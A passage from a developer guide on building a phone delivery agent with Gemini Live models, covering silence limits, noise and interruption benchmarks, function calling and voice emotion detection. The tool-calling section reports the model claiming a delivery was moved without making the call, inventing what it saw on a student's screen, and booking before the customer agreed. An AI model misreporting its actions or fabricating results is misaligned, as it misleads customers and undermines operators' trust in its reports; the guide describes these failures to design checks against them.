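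Turning interruptions off avoids this, but customers then have to wait for every reply to finish before they can correct anything. A program can't change the setting while the connection is open, so if the shop only needs to keep one legal notice from being interrupted, it would do better to play a recording of it.

### A pause in the middle of an order number

Suppose the customer pauses three times while reading out an eight-digit order number, for 0.3 seconds between two groups of digits, 0.7 seconds while turning over the receipt, and 1.5 seconds while looking for their glasses.

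| Silence limit | Pauses that end the turn too early | Waiting over twenty replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | All three | 2 seconds |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.7 and 1.5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 0.8 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 2.0 seconds | None | 40 seconds |

With the default limit, the model gets only part of the number and starts to reply that it can't find the order. The customer, still reading, interrupts it, and the remaining digits arrive as a new turn.

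In *Gemini Live API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, AshishBhuta describes the same problem with 3.1 Flash Live on a larger scale. Users spoke for 90 to 100 seconds with pauses of one to three seconds, and the transcript sometimes contained only the last part. A reply confirms that this is expected behavior, gives 2,000 milliseconds as the maximum silence limit, and recommends manual control for longer pauses.

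Raising the limit to two seconds for the whole call is a poor solution because it adds 24 seconds of silence over twenty replies, compared with the default, to protect what may be a single turn. If the customer would need ten seconds to repeat the number, the longer limit wastes more time than it saves.

A better approach is to use different limits for different questions, which Google's "hybrid" method allows. The server keeps detecting speech, but the shop's program can end a turn early by sending an `audio_stream_end` signal. The shop could set the server's limit to two seconds and have its own detector end the turn after half a second, except when the agent has just asked for an order number. With fully manual control, the program marks the start and end of speech, and it has to include a little sound from before the start because the server no longer adds any. Letting customers type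 the number on their keypad would be even simpler.

The shop should test the silence setting before building on it. In *gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview ignores automatic_activity_detection.silence_duration_ms*, cyh0530 reports setting it to ten seconds, but the model answered either almost immediately or well before ten seconds had passed. A two-second maximum would explain why the model didn't wait ten seconds, but not why it sometimes hardly waited at all. Another developer reports in *[Bug] Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* that on outgoing calls through LiveKit, the system detected no speech for the first 10 to 17 seconds while customers repeated "hello?" or hung up. Either fault could lie in the software around the model. LiveKit lets developers replace Google's detection with LiveKit's own turn detection model, so they can compare the two.

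Models that decide for themselves when to speak face the same trade-off between waiting through pauses and replying quickly. *D2*, an October 2026 paper, describes a way to convert a turn-based speech model into one that listens while it talks and decides at fixed intervals whether to speak. At intervals of 0.08 seconds, the model waited through only 21.3% of pauses but replied in 0.52 seconds. At 1.04 seconds, it waited through 61.6% but took 1.38 seconds to reply.

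### What the noise claim covers

A noisy room can cause three different problems on the shop's phone line:

- The model mishears the customer because a passing truck drowns out "Friday".
- The model responds to speech meant for someone else, such as the television presenter's "Thursday" or the customer telling a child to get off the sofa.
- The agent stops talking because the customer coughs or says "mm-hm".

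Fortin and Schaeff claim that the model is better at separating relevant speech from "environmental sounds like traffic or television". That covers the first problem and about half of the second. It doesn't cover the remark to the child, which the customer says clearly but not to the agent. It also doesn't cover the third problem, because a customer's own cough or "mm-hm" isn't an environmental sound.

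They make the claim under the heading of "higher task completion rates" in noisy places, but give no rate for the old model or the new one. Wu and Ding give none either. eWeek, a technology news site, overstated the evidence by describing the model's 36.1% score on Audio MultiChallenge as a measure of staying on track despite a loud TV or passing traffic. That benchmark mainly tests whether a model remembers what was said, follows instructions and handles spoken corrections.

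Ignoring everyone except the customer would also be a mistake. *Still Between Us?* (2026) tests voice assistants on interruptions by a third person, which it divides into "ignorable" and "actionable". If the customer's partner calls out "Not Friday, we're away!", the agent should ask the customer to confirm this. The evaluation also penalizes assistants that treat the two voices as one speaker.

### What tests of noise and interruptions found

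Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025) tested these problems separately in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* by playing synthetic speech to five voice models while the models were talking. They used 200 interruptions, 99 short acknowledgments such as "mm-hmm", 100 remarks to another person and 100 clips of a different voice talking about something else. They made the last group 15 decibels quieter, muffled it and added an echo, so it sounds roughly like a television across the room. The table shows how often three of the five models did the right thing.

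| Sound during the reply | Right response | Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | GPT-4o Realtime | Amazon Nova Sonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user interrupts | Answer it | 33% | 78% | 24% |
| The user says "mm-hmm" | Carry on | 93% | 70% | 98% |
| The user talks to someone else | Carry on | 99% | 2% | 90% |
| Someone talks in the background | Carry on | 30% | 4% | 98% |

Google's 2025 model responded to the background voice in 70% of trials, so it handled television poorly. It also took 2.2 seconds to stop for a real interruption, compared with 0.23 seconds for OpenAI's model. A model that rarely stops will do well on three of these four tests, so the scores are only useful together.

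By the next generation, turn-taking had become a bigger problem for Google than noise. Ray and colleagues tested 2.5 Flash Native Audio, the model Google compared 3.1 with, on 114 simulated retail calls, adding one difficulty at a time. It completed 45% of the tasks with clear audio and 40% with traffic, chatter, barking dogs and a poor connection. It completed only 33% when callers coughed, interrupted, said "mm-hmm" or made asides such as "hold on", with no added noise. Noise therefore accounted for about five lost tasks, a difference small enough to be partly luck, and turn-taking for about thirteen.

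One of their sample calls shows these errors. The customer says "Jigsaw first" over the agent, which stops talking and then stays silent for five seconds. Soon afterwards, the customer says "Give me a moment" to someone else, and the agent breaks off its question to answer, "Sure, take your time."

Across all the realistic calls, Google's model correctly ignored coughs, acknowledgments and asides 54% of the time, while OpenAI's did so 6% of the time. But OpenAI's model scored 100% for responding to customers and giving way to interruptions, and Google's scored 69%.

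The most direct evidence on 3.1 Flash Live comes from *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*. Twelve people recorded 100 requests with natural pauses and hesitations, mostly on built-in microphones and sometimes with mild background noise. The model started talking before the speaker had finished in 15 of the 78 turns it answered (19.2%), compared with 13 of 92 (14.1%) for its predecessor. This difference could easily be chance. On the recordings with pauses, the new model completed 50% of the tasks and the old one 44%. The recordings were too quiet to test the claim about television.

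The developers of joespeaking found that the move to 3.1 also cured most of their echo problems, but they still reported stalls in turn-taking.

"Mm-hm" deserves its own test, because an agent that stops quickly when interrupted can still mistake the sound for an answer. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (November 2026) compared Spanish-speaking phone agents. An agent built with Pipecat stopped fastest when someone interrupted, after a median of 0.34 seconds, while OpenAI's GPT-Live took 1.24 seconds. But the Pipecat agent treated an "ajá" ("uh-huh") as the other side's answer ten times, and GPT-Live did so once. In 3 of its 15 calls, the Pipecat agent recorded an agreement right after such a sound. The comparison wasn't designed to test this difference and didn't include Gemini, but a shop's agent could similarly mistake a customer's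 "mm-hm" for a choice while it lists the available days.

Scores from different benchmarks don't combine well, because each defines interruptions and acknowledgments in its own way, as *TurnBench* (2026) points out.

### Proactive audio and what followed it

Google already had an optional feature, proactive audio, that lets the model stay silent when speech isn't meant for the agent. Google Cloud offered it in preview with 2.5 Flash Native Audio and said the model would respond only to queries directed at the device. In the shop's case, the model would not respond to the remark to the child.

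3.1 Flash Live didn't support proactive audio, and Google told developers moving from 2.5 to remove the setting from their code. Google was advertising better handling of background television while withdrawing the option that dealt with it most directly. The model may have become better at ignoring a television without that option, but developers who had relied on it had to test this from scratch.

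Writing "ignore the television" in the agent's instructions is worth trying but may not be enough. *Instruct-FD* (2026) tested whether voice models follow instructions about when to speak. Gemini Live followed an instruction to give short acknowledgments when the user checked that it was listening, but failed to give them between the clauses of a long story. The instructions also go to the model, so they may not stop the server's detector from cutting off a reply when a television presenter starts talking. Proactive audio may have had the same limit, since Google describes it as letting the model choose whether to answer, not whether to keep talking.

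For Gemini 3.8 Live, Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* says the model can distinguish between "direct engagement and background chatter" and stay silent when appropriate. This sounds like built-in proactive audio, but Google DeepMind again gives no error rate. The capabilities guide still explains how to turn on proactive audio but doesn't list it in its comparison of 3.8 and 3.1, so developers have to test whether the setting works with 3.8.

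Li and Crew list "proactive video" among the new features of Gemini 4 Live. The name suggests that the model can decide when to speak about what the camera shows, which wouldn't help in a phone call.

### A test for the shop

A developer can test all three problems with recorded clips and a program that plays them into the Live API at set times. Colleagues with different voices can record the speech, and the program should convert it to phone quality. Lin and colleagues' method works well for simulating a television in the background. It uses a different voice, 15 decibels quieter, with a slight echo. Fifty clips of each of the six kinds make 300, or about 100 minutes of testing if each takes 20 seconds.

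| Clip | Right response | Error rate to record |
|---|---|---|
| A request with a day or number in it, played with and without traffic | Get the detail right | Wrong details, in noise and in quiet |
| Television, half during a reply and half during silence | Carry on, or stay silent | False stops and false answers |
| A remark to someone else in the room | Don't treat it as a request | False answers |
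| A cough or "mm-hm" during a reply | Carry on | False stops, and actions taken without consent |
| "No, wait, Friday" during a reply | Stop and answer | Missed interruptions, and seconds taken to stop |
| An order number with a pause of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds | Wait for the rest | Turns cut short |

The requests should include some one-word answers, because settings that screen out coughs can also screen out "yes". To tell whether an order number was cut off, the developer should check the log for the end of the turn, because the customer's next digits may cancel the reply before anyone hears it.

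Google's instructions for coding agents, as copied by SkillsMP, recommend headphones for microphone tests so that the model doesn't pick up its own voice and interrupt itself. Feeding in recordings digitally also avoids this. But some customers will use a speakerphone, so it's worth finishing the tests with a few real speakerphone calls.

Fifty clips are enough to reveal a common problem but not to rule out a rare one. If five of the fifty produce errors, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. Even with no errors, it could be as high as about 6%.

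The shop should then change one setting at a time and run the same clips again, starting with silence limits of 0.5 and 0.8 seconds and with low start sensitivity. When comparing the results, it should weigh each error by its consequences rather than just count errors. A false stop delays the customer by a couple of seconds, while moving a delivery because someone said "mm-hm" sends a van to an empty house.

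## Calling tools during a conversation

When a shop's customer asks to change a delivery, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live can't make the change itself. It has to send a function call to the shop's program, and the customer hears nothing from the model until the program returns the result.

### From a spoken request to a booking

The developer lists the available functions in the configuration that opens the session. The model never sees the code behind them, so it relies on each function's name, description and parameters. Google's *Live API best practices* recommends stating in the description when the model should make the call. The shop's booking function could look like this:

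```python
move_delivery = {
    "name": "move_delivery",
    "description": "Moves an order to a new delivery slot. Call this only "
                   "after you have offered the customer a slot from "
                   "get_free_slots and the customer has clearly said yes.",
    "parameters": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
            "order_number": {"type": "string", "description": "Eight digits"},
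            "slot_id": {"type": "string", "description": "From get_free_slots"},
        },
        "required": ["order_number", "slot_id"],
    },
}
```

The order number is a string because a numeric type would drop a leading zero. The shop declares `get_order` and `get_free_slots` in the same way and adds all three to the session settings:

```python
"tools": [{"function_declarations": [get_order, get_free_slots, move_delivery]}]
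```

When the customer asks for Friday and reads out the order number, the model picks a function and fills in the arguments from what it heard. Google's server sends the request to the shop's program:

```json
{"toolCall": {"functionCalls": [
  {"id": "call-1", "name": "get_order",
   "args": {"order_number": "04821390"}}]}}
```

The program looks up the order and replies with the same `id`, which tells the server which call the result belongs to:

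```json
{"toolResponse": {"functionResponses": [
  {"id": "call-1", "name": "get_order",
   "response": {"item": "fence panels", "delivery": "Thursday 10 December"}}]}}
```

The other two calls use the same pair of messages.

| Function | Arguments from the model | Result from the shop | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | 04821390 | Fence panels, due Thursday 10 December | Asks for free slots |
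| `get_free_slots` | 04821390 | F1: Friday 8–12; F2: Friday 1–5 | Offers both and waits |
| `move_delivery` | 04821390, F2 | Moved to Friday 11 December, 1–5 | Tells the customer |

Because the shop returns slot IDs, the model only has to copy "F2" and doesn't need to work out the date of next Friday.

The phone program from the section on opening a session needs one new function and two new branches. `shop` stands for the shop's own database code, `phone.jobs` is a dictionary, `phone.cancelled` is a set, and `phone.tasks` is a list.

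```python
import json

async def run_calls(session, phone, calls):
    answers = []
    for call in calls:
        key = (call.name, json.dumps(call.args, sort_keys=True))
        job = phone.jobs.get(key)
        if job is None or job.done():        # not already running
            job = asyncio.create_task(shop(call.name, call.args))
            phone.jobs[key] = job
        answers.append(types.FunctionResponse(
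            id=call.id, name=call.name, response=await job))
    answers = [a for a in answers if a.id not in phone.cancelled]
    if answers:
        await session.send_tool_response(function_responses=answers)

# In play_reply, before "if not content: continue":
            if event.tool_call:
                phone.tasks.append(asyncio.create_task(
                    run_calls(session, phone, event.tool_call.function_calls)))
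            if event.tool_call_cancellation:
                phone.cancelled.update(event.tool_call_cancellation.ids)
```

The loop checks for function calls before it checks for `server_content`, because a function call message doesn't contain that field. In the reverse order, the program would skip the call and the model would wait for a result that never comes. The database lookup runs as a separate task so that the program can keep listening for interruptions.

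### How long the customer waits

Function calls in 3.1 Flash Live are synchronous, so the model "will not start responding" until it has the result. If the model made three 1.5-second lookups in a row, they would add 4.5 seconds of silence to the usual 1.76 seconds per reply at minimal thinking, and a customer would wait about 6.3 seconds.

It shouldn't do that anyway, because the customer has to agree to a slot before the booking. Stopping to ask also splits the silence into two shorter pauses.

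| Design | Silence before the offer | Silence after the customer agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Three functions, 1.5 seconds each | 4.8 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Order and slots in one function of 1.5 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| The same two functions, 0.3 seconds each | 2.1 seconds | 2.1 seconds |

These figures are probably too low, since the model also needs time to process each result. The functions in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* returned results instantly, yet 3.1 Flash Live made its first call an average of 2.21 seconds after the speaker finished and started speaking at 3.95 seconds.

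Combining functions is the best remedy because it removes a round trip and gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake. In the same benchmark, the model completed 69.4% of the easy, single-step tasks but only 30.0% of the hard ones. Google advises that the model "performs best on tasks with single function calls". The shop could also look up recent orders by phone number before it answers the call, though a matching number doesn't prove who is calling.

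Another option is to tell the model to say "One moment, I'll check" before it makes a function call. It may not always comply. Without a specific instruction, it used such openers in 31.7% of its benchmark responses. It is more reliable to have the program play a recording whenever a function call arrives. The recording should be short and shouldn't invite an answer, because a customer who says "OK, thanks" could interrupt the model and cancel the function call.

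### Which built-in tools it supported

Google runs some tools on its own servers, so the developer only has to turn them on. Google's *Tool use with Live API* and the model page together give this list for 3.1 Flash Live:

| Built-in tool | Supported | What the shop can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search grounding | Yes | |
| Code execution | No | Write a calculator function |
| File search | No | Write a function that searches its own manuals |
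| Google Maps grounding | No | Write a function that checks delivery areas |
| URL context (reading a given web page) | No | Write a function that fetches the page |

Search grounding lets the model base an answer on Google Search results, and a developer can use it alongside custom functions in the same session. It would help answer a question like whether rain is likely on Friday. For prices and opening hours, the shop should use its own data, since a search might find an old page or a different branch. Google's guide says that grounding "prevents hallucinations", but this is an overstatement because a model can still misread a good source.

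The lack of Maps grounding is slightly surprising, because Google had announced it for Gemini 3 models on 18 March 2026, eight days before releasing 3.1 Flash Live.

### How calls go wrong

Google's 90.8% score for function calling came from tests with clean synthetic speech. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* found that 3.1 Flash Live completed 54% of tasks with hesitant human speakers, up from 49% for its predecessor. The model scored 0.817 out of 1 for making the right calls and no others, but 0.588 for getting the arguments right.

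A correct call doesn't guarantee a correct outcome either. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between producing a call, sending it and confirming what happened afterward. The shop needs its own checks at each step.

#### The model makes no call

The agent says "That's moved to Friday for you", but the log contains no `move_delivery` call. Developers had complained about missing calls in the 2.5 models. In *Live API Native Model doesnt do Function Calls*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Google recommended its September 2025 version as much better, but a developer replied that it had the same problems, "if not worse".

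Clear conditions in the function descriptions should help. The shop should also send a text confirming each change, triggered by the database rather than the model. If the agent promises a text and none arrives, the customer has a reason to call back before Thursday. After each call, the program can flag any transcript that mentions a new date when the database shows no change.

#### The model mishears the order number

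If no order has the wrong number, `get_order` returns an error and the agent can ask again. It's more serious if the number belongs to someone else's order. The agent should read the digits back and ask for a surname or postcode, and the program should refuse to return any order details unless the number and that detail both match. Checking a name can also fail, as in Ray and colleagues' example of a customer who can't get through authentication because the agent misheard their name over the noise.

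3.1 Flash Live is particularly weak at handling corrections. When speakers changed a detail mid-sentence, it completed 35.3% of the tasks and its predecessor completed 47.1%. Both results are poor, but the gap is only about two recordings, so it doesn't show that the new model is worse.

Google Cloud's *Best practices with Gemini Live API* suggests supplying a custom vocabulary, so that a brand such as "QwikPay" doesn't become "QuickPay" and fail to match a record. This improves the transcript but may not improve the tool call's arguments, so the shop should log both.

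#### The model repeats a call

If the customer says "Hello?" while the booking is running, the server treats this as an interruption and sends a `toolCallCancellation` message, but the shop's database may already have made the change. The model then makes the same booking call again, so the log shows two matching calls with a cancellation between them.

Google says developers can try to undo the effects of a canceled call. For the shop, it's simpler to use calls that can safely be repeated. "Move order 04821390 to slot F2" has the same result however many times it runs, while "move the delivery one day later" would push the panels to Saturday if it ran twice. If the customer interrupted to change their mind, though, the model needs confirmation that the first booking went through, which the program should send as a text message over the open session.

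Duplicates can also occur without an interruption. marcelo7 reported this with a 2.5 model in *Multimodal Live API (v1beta) triggers identical tool calls twice in rapid succession*. The person who replied couldn't reproduce it and recommended handling duplicates in the application. The code above compares the function name and arguments, because a repeated call may have a new `id`, and doesn't start a second job while the first is still running.

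A dropped connection creates a similar risk. The server doesn't issue a usable resumption handle while a function is running, so the program has to resume from an earlier point, and the resumed session may not include the model's earlier request for the booking.

Tool calls can also be cancelled for reasons other than the caller's actions. In *Gemini3.1 live preview model drops mid conversation for odd seconds*, pddotabdur found "server cancelled tool calls" in the logs of phone calls that went silent. A reply on LiveKit's forum attributed the problem to the model's restrictions on mid-session updates. LiveKit now says those updates work with version 1.8.2 or later of its Python plugin, so updating the plugin is the first thing to try.

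#### The model acts without confirmation

In the log, the model calls `get_free_slots` and then immediately calls `move_delivery`, without offering the customer the free slots first. In the benchmark, it made 16.9% of its first calls before the speaker had finished. This is harmless for a lookup, but a customer who says "Put it on Friday, no, actually, Saturday" could end up with both days booked.

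The condition in the function description is only an instruction, and the model can ignore it, so the program should refuse any booking unless the model has finished a turn since the slots came back. This check doesn't prove that the customer agreed. Checking the transcript for "yes" is also risky, because transcripts arrive separately and in no guaranteed order, so the "yes" may appear after the booking request. For a change that costs money, the customer could press 1 on the keypad to confirm.

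#### The model invents a result

In *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview not following system instructions*, a developer describes a coding tutor that asks students to share their screen. The developer had told the model not to say it could see the screen until it received a specific message. But when a student only said that the exercise was finished, the model claimed to see the student's function and praised it, even though nothing was on the screen. In the delivery call, the equivalent would be promising a morning slot when the database had returned only afternoon slots.

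The shop's functions should never return an empty result, because a message such as "No free slots on Friday; offer Monday" leaves the agent less room to invent an answer. A reviewer, human or AI, can then compare what the agent said with what the functions returned. Under Bogavelli and colleagues' rules, the reviewer should check all the function results, the customer's words, the instructions and the current date before calling a statement invented. Reasonable inferences, such as working out an arrival time from a departure time and a duration, don't count as errors.

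### Background calls in Gemini 3.8 Live

An asynchronous call lets the model keep talking while the function runs, though the function takes just as long. If the slot search is slow, the customer can ask whether the driver will take away the packaging and get an answer before the search finishes.

Google had offered this as an option with 2.5 Flash Native Audio, left it out of 3.1 and made it the default in Gemini 3.8 Live. One benefit of leaving it out is that 3.1 waits for a tool's result. A reply in *Gemini Live speaks twice after a tool call*, a thread on LiveKit's forum, explains that 2.5 could speak once before the result arrived and again afterward, and recommends 3.1 as a fix.

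Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* describes two settings for each function. `NON_BLOCKING`, the default, lets the conversation continue and suits lookups. `BLOCKING` makes the model wait and suits payments, bookings and other changes that are hard to reverse. A shop that moves from 3.1 to 3.8 without changing its code would therefore lose this safeguard, and the model could tell the customer the delivery had moved before the database accepted the change. `move_delivery` should be `BLOCKING`, though new speech from the customer can still cancel it.

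When a background result arrives, the program can choose how the model uses it:

- `WHEN_IDLE`, the default, waits for a pause in the conversation.
- `INTERRUPT` makes the model announce the result immediately, even if that means dropping the question it was answering.
- `SILENT` stores the result for later. The model may still mention it occasionally.

If several lookups finish separately under `WHEN_IDLE`, the model answers each one aloud. The program can avoid this by sending the results together. `WHEN_IDLE` and the other options work with Gemini 3.8 Live, but sending one to the Extended Thinking preview closes the session with error 1007.

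Background calls work best for slow functions. Pydantic, whose software can connect to Gemini Live, warns in its documentation that a fast result can interrupt a sentence the model has barely started. Customers can still trigger a duplicate call by asking "Are you there?" while they wait, so Google Cloud suggests having the model say that it's working on the request.

LiveKit's `tool_behavior` setting applies to every function in the session, so developers can't use it to run the lookups in the background while making the conversation wait for the booking.

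## Detecting tone and emotion in the voice

When the hardware shop's customer says "Friday's fine, I suppose", the agent should be able to tell from their voice whether they mean it. Google claimed that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was better at this than its predecessor, but the new model lacked the older one's setting for detecting tone. In the most direct test so far, it usually acted on the caller's words rather than their tone, even when it could identify the tone.

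### What Google claimed and what developers could switch on

Wu and Ding wrote that in Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience, the model recognized "acoustic nuances like pitch and pace" better than 2.5 Flash Native Audio. They said it was also better at adjusting its response when users expressed frustration or confusion. Fortin and Schaeff repeated the claim about pitch and pace for developers using the Live API, but not the one about frustration. They added that the model better understood "tone, emphasis and intent". Neither post gave figures for these improvements.

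Google's developer page for the model advertises "acoustic nuance detection" but lists affective dialogue as "not yet supported". Affective dialogue is a Live API feature that adapts the style of a reply to the emotion in the user's voice. A comparison table in the April 2026 version of Google's capabilities guide listed it as supported in the 2.5 model but not in 3.1.

Both can be true, because 3.1 Flash Live receives the caller's audio whatever the settings and so could respond to a sigh without affective dialogue. Google also made the frustration claim about a finished customer-service product, to which its engineers could have added instructions or components that developers using the Live API didn't get. But Google didn't say whether affective dialogue was on in the 2.5 model when it compared the two models. If it was off, the comparison left out the older model's main feature for handling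 tone.

With 3.1 Flash Live, a developer could still:

- write an instruction such as "if the customer sounds upset, offer to put them through to a colleague";
- have the model report the caller's tone, for example as an argument in a function call;
- run a separate emotion classifier on the sound and send its label to the model as text.

*Reading the Mood Behind Words* (2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which a classifier put an emotion label, such as "[Angry]", in front of each transcript before a language model processed it. The classifier was right for 72% of the participants' speech, so more than a quarter of the labels would have misled the language model.

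As with proactive audio, the October version of Google's guide explains how to turn on affective dialogue (with `enable_affective_dialog` and the `v1beta` version of the API) but doesn't state whether Gemini 3.8 Live supports it.

### Four steps from a sound to a reply

"Detecting emotion" can mean any of four things:

1. **Measuring the sound**, such as its pitch, pace and loudness.
2. **Labeling the expression**: this caller sounds irritated.
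3. **Inferring the feeling**: this caller is irritated.
4. **Changing the reply**, for example by apologizing or fetching a person.

Google's claim about pitch and pace concerns measurement. Its other claim, about what Wu and Ding call users' "expressions of frustration or confusion", involves labeling those expressions and replying to them. Wu and Ding don't claim that the model knows how anyone feels. A system can get one step right and the next one wrong, as four difficult callers show.

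| Caller | What the sound shows | Likely mistake | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "Oh, wonderful, Friday" sarcastically | Drawn-out words, perhaps a lower pitch | Takes it as agreement | Ask whether another day would be better |
| Has a naturally flat voice | Little change in pitch | Hears boredom or coldness | Carry on as usual |
| Speaks Mandarin | Pitch that rises and falls with each word | Hears agitation | Carry on as usual |
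| Says "I've stayed in three times for this" calmly | Ordinary pitch and pace | Hears a contented customer | Apologize and offer a person |

**Sarcasm** sounds different in English and Mandarin. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured 66 acoustic features in English sitcoms and Mandarin stand-up comedy. Sarcastic English was lower in pitch and had louder peaks, while sarcastic Mandarin had longer pauses and more rises and falls. The two Qwen models tested relied instead on high pitch and irregular pauses in both languages. When the researchers changed only those two features in sincere recordings, the models labeled up to 60% of the recordings sarcastic. The same changes also led Gemini 3 Flash Preview to mistake sincere speech for sarcasm.

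Even a program built to detect sarcasm performs worse on spontaneous speech than on scripted speech. *ProSarc* (Singh, Sood and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score of 75.3 out of 100 on sitcom clips but 62.9 on spontaneous speech. F1 penalizes both missed sarcasm and false alarms.

A flat voice may be a person's normal way of talking or a symptom of a condition such as Parkinson's disease. Unlike a friend, a phone agent hearing a caller for the first time has no baseline for how that person usually sounds. An earlier recording of the same person might help in principle, though it did little to help the models in the pain experiment described below.

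A tonal language uses pitch to tell words apart. In Mandarin, *mā* means "mother" and *mǎ* means "horse", so a model has to set aside the pitch that belongs to the word before it can judge the speaker's mood. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested "Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio", apparently 3.1's predecessor, since the paper cites Google's Live API announcement for it. In Chinese, the model failed 67 of 190 everyday conversations, and 43.3% of those failures came from ignoring how the user spoke. When a user sarcastically called something "perfect", the model replied that it was glad the user liked it. These results don't show that Mandarin's tones caused the failures, because the researchers didn't analyze the English failures in the same way.

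**Calm anger** is probably the easiest of the four for current models, because the anger is in the words.

### Do audio models use the tone or the words?

In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026), Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou tested 3.1 Flash Live and three rivals as the agent in three kinds of call. A 911 dispatcher phones back a caller who insists, crying, that everything is fine. A bank officer checks an $8,400 transfer that the customer authorizes in a frightened voice. A recruiter signs up a volunteer whose enthusiasm is sarcastic. In comparison calls, the caller opened with the same words in a calm or sincere voice. The voices were synthetic, but five human listeners recognized the intended emotion every time.

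The researchers also tried two extra instructions. One told the agent to pay attention to how the caller sounded. The other added that the agent shouldn't act on the words alone if the tone suggested distress, pressure or insincerity. The table shows how often 3.1 Flash Live acted on the voice.

| Caller | No extra instruction | "Pay attention" | "Don't act on the words alone" |
|---|---|---|---|
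| Crying | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Frightened | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sarcastic | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

When Bartelds and colleagues played the model the opening line and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, it usually answered correctly. A text model given only the words almost never guessed distress or fear. Five runs per cell are too few to estimate a precise failure rate, but 15 failures in 15 runs without extra instructions are hard to attribute to chance.

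Google does better on a benchmark from Hume, a voice AI company. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) had people rate spoken replies on a five-point scale. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live came first, with 3.76, in the part where callers agree to something in a tone that signals hesitation, fear, anger or confusion. The 2.5 model scored slightly higher than 3.1, by 4.02 to 3.89, on staying useful with hostile or urgent callers and poor audio. Hume isn't a neutral judge. *Wired* reported in January 2026 that Google DeepMind was hiring Hume's chief executive and licensing its technology.

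The two results may be compatible, because Hume's raters judged the model's replies, while Bartelds and colleagues looked at its decisions. A sympathetic reply would please a rater even if it didn't help the caller. With the stronger instruction, the agents in the 911 calls mentioned the caller's distress more often, but 3.1 Flash Live still hung up every time.

The best independent check on Google's comparison with 2.5 doesn't support it. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) built 183 scenarios in which the words stay the same but the sound changes which function the agent should call. For example, a debtor who offers $40 while sobbing should get a hardship review, while one who offers it calmly should be able to pay. Each system was also tested on the transcript alone. To pass, a system's choices had to improve more with the audio than those of a cascade, which converts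 speech to text before choosing.

Of the seven real-time agents that could take this test, only the Gemini 2.5 native audio model passed. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Gemini 3.8 Live both failed, though 3.1 Flash Live would have passed if Mangla had left out seven calls in which noise covers a word. The result isn't only about emotion, because the scenarios also include alarms, second voices and children placing bets. The recordings are also a weakness, because an AI judge that agreed with people on only a third of a sample approved most of them, and some of the emotions may be hard for anyone to hear.

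Frustration, the emotion Google named, seems especially difficult. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), Luo, Lu and Salam recorded 353 tasks in four versions, pairing neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated synthetic voice. They tested eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro but no Live model.

| What the model or listener heard | Result |
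|---|---|
| Frustrated voice, neutral words | At most 3.1% of clips called frustrated |
| Frustrated words | 40% to 75% called frustrated |
| Strong acted anger, neutral words | 73% to 100% detected by seven of the eight models |
| People judging frustrated and neutral voices | 65.3% correct, where guessing gives 50% |

The voice sounded only mildly frustrated, and people often missed it too. But shops mostly deal with mild frustration, and an agent hardly needs special skill to notice frustration once a customer is shouting.

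*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) found a similar result with real feelings instead of acted ones. It tested seven models on 4,658 recordings of 51 people, made during an experiment that had them hold a hand in ice water or warm water. When the speakers read neutral sentences, all seven models did no better than chance at telling whether they were in pain. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 50.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, a live voice model, scored 49.6%. A reference recording of the same speaker barely helped. When the speakers stated their pain rating aloud, both models scored about 99%.

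Li and colleagues then looked inside an open model, Qwen2.5-Omni. A simple classifier could detect pain from the model's early layers 74.1% of the time, so information about pain had reached the model. Much of it was lost in later layers, before the model answered. Google hasn't published enough about 3.1 Flash Live to tell whether it loses this information too.

Google's models seem to have improved at recognizing emotion in the voice. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), Chen, Guo and colleagues played Gemini 2.5 Pro neutral sentences spoken in emotional voices. It named the emotion correctly 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. For laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, it was correct only 15.7% of the time. By June 2026, 3.1 Flash Live could recognize crying and fear when asked a yes-or-no question. That task is easier, so the two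 results don't show how much the models improved. For strong emotions, the bigger problem now seems to be getting the model to act on the emotion it detects.

In Mangla's tests, the four best systems, none of them a Live model, benefited from emotional tone only when the instructions said how to respond to it. For the shop, a specific rule such as "If the customer agrees to a day but sounds reluctant, offer another day before booking" is much better than "be empathetic".

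### A test with identical words

The shop can test this with sentences its own callers might say. *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recommends sentences whose wording is neutral but whose tone should change the answer. "So it's coming on Friday" would work, but "I'm fed up with waiting" wouldn't, because the model could respond correctly from a transcript alone.

1. Write ten such sentences. Have five colleagues say each one in a neutral and a frustrated voice, for 100 recordings, and convert them to phone quality. Include someone with a naturally flat voice and the languages customers speak.
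2. Ask someone who doesn't know the intended tones to label the recordings. Replace any they get wrong, since the model can't fairly be blamed for those.
3. Play each recording to the agent in a new session, as part of an ordinary call, and save the reply and any function calls.
4. In separate sessions, ask the model whether the speaker sounds frustrated. Then give it the words and the tone as text and ask which of two replies fits better.
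5. Have someone who hasn't heard the customer listen to each reply and guess which tone it answers.

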